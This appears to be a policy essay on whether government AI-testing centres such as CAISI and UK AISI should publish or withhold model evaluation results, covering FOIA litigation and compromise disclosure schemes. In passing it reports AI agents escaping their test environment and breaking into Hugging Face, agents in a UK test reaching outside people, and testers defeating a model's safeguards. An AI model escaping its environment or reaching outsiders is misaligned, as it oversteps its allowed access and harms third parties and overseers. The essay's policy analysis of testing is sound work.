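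Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collects the main objections to the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, an expert on disclosing software flaws, warns that the Carnegie Mellon team has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warns that a single store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target". Alex Stamos, a security executive, sees no need for government involvement and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already tasked with raising awareness of flaws. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) prefers decentralised disclosure under shared norms, and points to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which the company gave powerful models directly to outside organisations.

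Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security firm, thinks the government has an important part in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. It knows more than most companies about what foreign attackers are after, so it can help a water company decide which of 50 patches to install first. This seems a better use of Gold Eagle than trying to check every flaw that models find.

The case for a government clearinghouse is stronger for findings about models than for software flaws. Companies can share reports of software flaws among themselves, but they can't see classified results or compare reduced-safeguard versions of their rivals' models. Moussouris's warning about a single target still applies, so the full records should stay with the teams that made them. CAISI could keep a register of agency summaries, have a few specialists triage anything above an alert threshold, and send reports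 of software flaws to Gold Eagle.

### FedRAMP and relying on other agencies' tests

Even when a report arrives quickly and legally, the agency that receives it may want to repeat the test. An official who approves a model based on someone else's work will still be blamed if the model fails. Gazlay, speaking about software flaws, said that before he tells anyone to act, "I need to see proof."

FedRAMP deals with the same reluctance over cloud services. An assessor examines a service's security once, and other agencies can reuse the documents. The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 tells agencies to presume that an existing assessment is adequate, though an agency can ask for more if it can demonstrate a need. Officials who rely on the shared assessment are therefore following the rule, and they have to explain themselves only if they want to repeat it.

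Agencies could adopt the same presumption for the common core. If 25 agencies want the result of a two-week test and each runs it separately, the work takes 50 weeks of testers' time. If one runs it and the other 24 each spend half a day reading sample transcripts and rescoring part of the log, the total is about four and a half weeks. An agency that finds a discrepancy could demand a full repeat, which would also benefit the others.

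Reusing assessments works less well for AI models than for cloud services in one respect, because an assessment of a model can go out of date so fast. If a central office took four months to approve a report and the vendor replaced the model after six, agencies would have only two months to use the report. The presumption should therefore begin as soon as the testing team signs the report and end on the report's expiry date. It should also cover only the model, so a health regulator would still need tests of the hospital's finished product.

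## What to publish and what to withhold

An agency that doubts another agency's result can ask to see the transcripts. People outside these agencies, including independent researchers, most members of Congress and state officials choosing software for schools, have only what the testers publish.

Testers don't have to release a whole report or lock it away. Its parts differ in who can use them and in what they give away:

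| Item | Who gains if it is public | What it could give away | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Researchers, who can find faulty ones | Answers that end up in training data; in some fields, dangerous details | Secret until the test retires, then publish the harmless ones |
| Methods: settings, tools, token limits, scoring rules | Other testers, who can repeat the work; buyers judging whether the test fits their job | Hints about what to train for | Publish, without the detailed plan of any task |
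| Scores | Buyers, states, researchers tracking progress | Which model would be the best tool for an attack | Job performance at once; dangerous capabilities after a delay |
| Thresholds | Developers, who can plan; legislators checking that companies get equal treatment | How capable a model can be without attracting attention | Publish the threshold in words, but not the cut-off score |
| Model names | Buyers | A weak safeguard on a product still on sale | Publish with the score, after the developer has had time for repairs |
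| Dates | Anyone asking whether a result is current or the testers had enough time | Unannounced release plans | Publish on release day |
| Failures to test | Buyers, who might otherwise assume that a model had passed | Areas where nobody has looked for weaknesses | Publish |

Testers already withhold model names fairly often. GAO did not say which of four chatbots gave which answers about attacks, the third joint exercise identified its models only by letter, and NIST's AITE programme listed scores for "Example Model 1". GAO's choice kept attackers from learning which product was weakest, but it also meant that a school district could not use the results to choose among the four.

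Disclosing that a model was not tested does little harm. NIST has said that CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but a buyer can't tell from that figure whether the model it is considering was tested.

### The case for secrecy

Test items lose much of their value once developers can train on them, and publishing a detailed account of the method can do some of the same damage. Suppose testers publish the plan of a simulated company network, from the stolen password at the start to the payroll server at the end. A developer could build 500 practice networks on that plan and train its next model on them. The model would score higher on the test without being better at attacking networks with a different layout.

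Published results can also save attackers time. If a criminal group needs 20 hours to get past a model's safeguards and find out how well it hacks, comparing ten models takes 200 hours. With a ranking from a trusted government laboratory, the group can spend its 20 hours on the best one.

A threshold can also reveal sensitive information. If the NSA set its threshold at the point where a model can defeat the defences of a typical American power station, anyone who learned the threshold would learn something about those defences.

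Keeping access to models may matter more than any of this. American developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and they can stop. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of the non-profit's lawsuit against four federal offices over AI secrecy, mentions that two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing some of the largest share offerings in history. A company preparing an offering won't want a government laboratory to publish a bad result a month before the sale. It could send the model later, or only the version with its safeguards on. The government would then lose access to the versions that worry it most.

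### The case for openness

Publishing detailed results lets outsiders catch mistakes that testers miss. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 with American models included SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned about two months earlier because so many of its tasks were faulty. CAISI published a separate score for each benchmark, so readers who knew about OpenAI's audit could disregard that one. NIST published both the formula and a score for AITE's emergency-recognition test, and anyone who compares them can see that something needs explaining. Reporting only that the model had passed would have hidden both problems.

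States buy models and write laws about them, so they need the test results, but they have no right to see the confidential versions. California state senator Josh Becker has filed a declaration supporting the suit, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

The complaint also points out that when rules are secret, Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and a company that is not a trusted partner can't find out why. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, independent evaluators could not know whether the government's review looks for agents that escape their test environment. By contrast, within about six weeks of the break-in, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups had published their own analysis based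 on roughly 1,300 agent transcripts.

Publication also makes political pressure easier to see. If a laboratory publishes every result on a fixed schedule, people notice when one is missing. Some critics fear that officials could alter CAISI's findings. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but with no published assessments, outsiders would find it very hard to tell.

### How each side can answer the other

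Supporters of openness can reply that attackers already know which models are dangerous, since OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached its highest cyber level. But a developer's announcement covers only its own model, while a common test would rank all the rivals, including any whose developers had made no announcement. This is a good reason to delay publishing rankings of dangerous capabilities, but not results on tasks such as summarising benefits rules.

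Supporters of publication can argue that it need not stop developers from granting access. UK AISI publishes results for named models, and OpenAI has still given it unprotected models and prototype safeguards. CAISI signed up three more developers while it was still publishing assessments. This evidence is not conclusive, because UK AISI may agree with developers beforehand on what it will publish, and CAISI's DeepSeek report was mainly about a model that anyone can download.

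Supporters of secrecy can answer that testers can find mistakes without the public's help. In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes found their errors by exchanging code and logs. That worked because all three had run the same test and wanted to know why their results differed. An agency that tests alone doesn't have this check unless someone arranges for another team to provide it.

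They can also argue that publication creates political pressure. An official has more reason to soften a finding that will be in the newspapers the next day, and testers may write more frankly for a few readers. A government could also publish selectively, for example by announcing that a Chinese model is behind while staying silent about an unsafe American one. A rule that covers every tested model and fixes the publication date in advance would deal with much of this.

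### The American record in 2026

CAISI was still publishing in the spring, when its DeepSeek V4 report gave scores and costs for named models. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement then disappeared from the web. Transformer attributes the removal to the Commerce Department, which gave no explanation. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. Both accounts could be right, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

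The June *Journal* article also gives an early account of the halt in publication. People familiar with the matter said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. The article calls the instruction a request in one place and something closer to a command in another. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans, but her quoted statement neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

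On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework for reviewing models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had met their deadline and begun talks on next steps. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures or when companies would start using the framework. An unnamed official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework had still not been made public.

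If the halt was meant to last only while the government carried out the order, the August announcement removed much of the reason for it, although other work under the order may have continued. That month Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre.

Accounts of the White House's role in CAISI differ. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios to help manage CAISI. The Associated Press' sources described a more recent arrangement in which CAISI officials report informally to one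 White House office. The informal reporting may have come before a formal move, but neither account makes this clear.

The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI did stop publishing its own reports on what particular frontier models can do, but the AP's claim is too broad if it includes work on methods. After June, NIST published the AITE road map, a draft of its TEVV-Athlon framework and, in November, a draft guide to uplift studies with CAISI's subject in its title. It also published AITE's scores for one unnamed open-source model. Scale AI published results from DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it built with CAISI.

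### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act from Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the bureau didn't answer within the 10 days the law allows for a decision on an urgent request, according to the complaint, which the group filed on 1 September.

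The group asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they accepted, and the criteria for granting access to models. It expressly left out the classified benchmark and its thresholds, which the government has most reason to protect. Some accounts of the case go further than the complaint. The group's web page says the review has no legal authority, while the complaint says only that the government hasn't identified any. Hale (2026) puts possible corruption in the headline of *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, but the complaint claims only that the public can't tell whether favouritism has influenced who gets access.

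The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known website that links to the government's letter, reports that the four offices found 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government is withholding it under exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents.

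The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, or the document may contain a few classified passages. If it does, the government would normally have to release the rest, but it claims that no part can reasonably be separated. The exemption for internal documents also raises questions, because it usually protects advice given before a decision rather than a final policy, and because Protect Democracy alleges that officials have already shown the framework to selected companies. If the group contests the exemptions, a judge will have to decide whether they apply.

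Even if the group won on every claim, it would not obtain a CAISI assessment, because it did not sue CAISI or NIST and did not ask for test results. Records requests are also slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days. The length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete would grow about 2.3-fold in that time, at the pace UK AISI estimated in February.

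### Britain and the developers' own accounts

UK AISI publishes results for named models along with its methods, which is roughly the opposite of what CAISI has done since June. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI gave the number of attempts, the token limit and the average number of steps completed, and explained that the simulated network had no active defenders. A water company could see from this both that the model was dangerous and that the test didn't cover a well-defended system.

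The institute keeps its biology and chemistry questions private. It can also describe how strong a safeguard is without explaining how to defeat it. For example, it reported that it spent six hours developing an attack on GPT-5.5. It has also disclosed an embarrassing failure, in which agents in one of its tests reached people outside the test.

Developers also describe government testing in the system cards they issue with new models. The cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable don't credit CAISI with finding any weaknesses, and a reader can't tell whether CAISI found nothing, found something confidential, or did not test the relevant part of the model. Developers also choose the wording and can leave out results they dislike. CAISI could remove some of this doubt by publishing one line on release day with the dates of its tests and the subjects they covered.

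### Has publication changed anything?

Government tests have led to changes in models, but developers usually learned of the problems privately. OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI defeated them, and it would have needed the details of the attack whether or not anyone published the result. GAO's report is slightly better evidence for publishing, because it may have led OpenAI to rerun the auditors' requests on a newer model and disclose the results. However, the companies said they had already been improving their safeguards.

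CAISI's cost comparisons would be useful to a buyer, but there is no clear public example of an agency choosing a different model because of them. Such a decision could easily go unnoticed, since GSA didn't say whether it would publish its own assessments.

The evidence on whether publishing results affects laws and policy is mixed. The *Journal* article says powerful models such as Mythos upset the administration's hands-off policy, and Anthropic and UK AISI had both published evidence about what Mythos could do. But CAISI had apparently tested the model too, which gave the government its own evidence, so the effect of the published results can't be isolated. Congress has also acted without disclosure. Protect Democracy wanted the terms of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, made public before lawmakers decided whether to extend the liability protections it relies on. Lawmakers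 extended the protections to 11 December while the terms were still secret.

Developers can fix their models using confidential reports, so the reason to publish results is mainly to help buyers, legislators and people who check the testers' work. The evidence so far shows that published results could help buyers and legislators, but not that they have done so.

### Middle courses

The easiest compromise is to publish the methods and keep the test items secret, and UK AISI's practice shows that this can work. Outsiders can then ask whether 10 attempts were enough or whether the token limit was too low. They can't check the answer key for questions they haven't seen, so someone with access still has to check the items.

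A delay can protect operators while they install a patch. For the invented Model Q, which could take over a pumping station through a flaw in Product R, the timetable might look like this:

| Date | What the testers publish |
|---|---|
| 1 April, when the model goes on sale | CAISI tested a pre-release version for cyber capability in March. It did not test chemistry or biology. |
| 30 April, when the patch is ready | The version planned for release failed in all 20 attempts to take over a control system. Testers did not try to get round its safeguards. |
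| 29 July, 90 days later | With reduced safeguards, the model succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts. |
| When the test retires | The harmless test items, and transcripts without the working attack. |

Some water companies will still not have installed the patch by July, so the third entry leaves out Product R's name. The delay also hurts buyers, who will have the full result for only about the last two months of Model Q's use if the developer replaces it after six. The dates should take effect automatically, and a named official should give written reasons for any extension. The June halt had no fixed end date and was still in force five months later.

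Publishing score bands instead of exact scores hides more from buyers than from attackers. Suppose the testers report only whether a score is below 25, from 25 to 49, from 50 to 74, or 75 and above. A buyer would care about the difference between a 52 and a 73, but both fall in the same band. Models that score 48 and 52 fall in different bands, even if the gap is due to chance. An attacker only needs to know which models are in the top band, and the published bands still show that.

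A published list of covered models can reveal roughly where a secret cut-off lies. If models that score 55, 60 and 64 on a public hacking test are not on the list, but models that score 68 and 71 are, the cut-off probably corresponds to a public score between 64 and 68. This estimate is rough because the agency's own test may rank models in a different order, but each addition to the list could narrow the range. The agency could instead publish only the number of covered models each year, though developers could still reveal that their models are covered.

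Outside experts with security clearances can check material withheld from the public. The Federation of American Scientists wants such experts to assess the NSA's standards, and wants public criteria for trusted partners based on the functions those partners perform. Those criteria needn't reveal anything about the benchmark. The experts could publish a short signed statement giving the number of transcripts they read, the mistakes they found and whether the public summary was fair. If they read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and found no scoring mistakes, the true rate of mistakes would probably be below 1 per cent. Readers would still have to trust the experts, so the agency under review should not choose them.

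Reports to the legislature would help with questions about political pressure. GAO, Congress's own auditor, has already tested models and published its conclusions while withholding its methods. A testing centre could send the relevant committees a confidential report twice a year, with every score and every case in which an official overruled the testers. Members could question officials in a closed hearing, but they couldn't repeat the details to voters, and few have staff who could spot a badly run test. GAO could lend them specialists.

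The centre could publish a few totals from the same report, such as 20 models tested, 6 flagged and 1 recommendation overruled. These totals would be of little use to an attacker. If the number of models tested fell to three the next year, the public would know that something had changed, and Congress could find out whether developers had stopped cooperating or the centre had run out of money.
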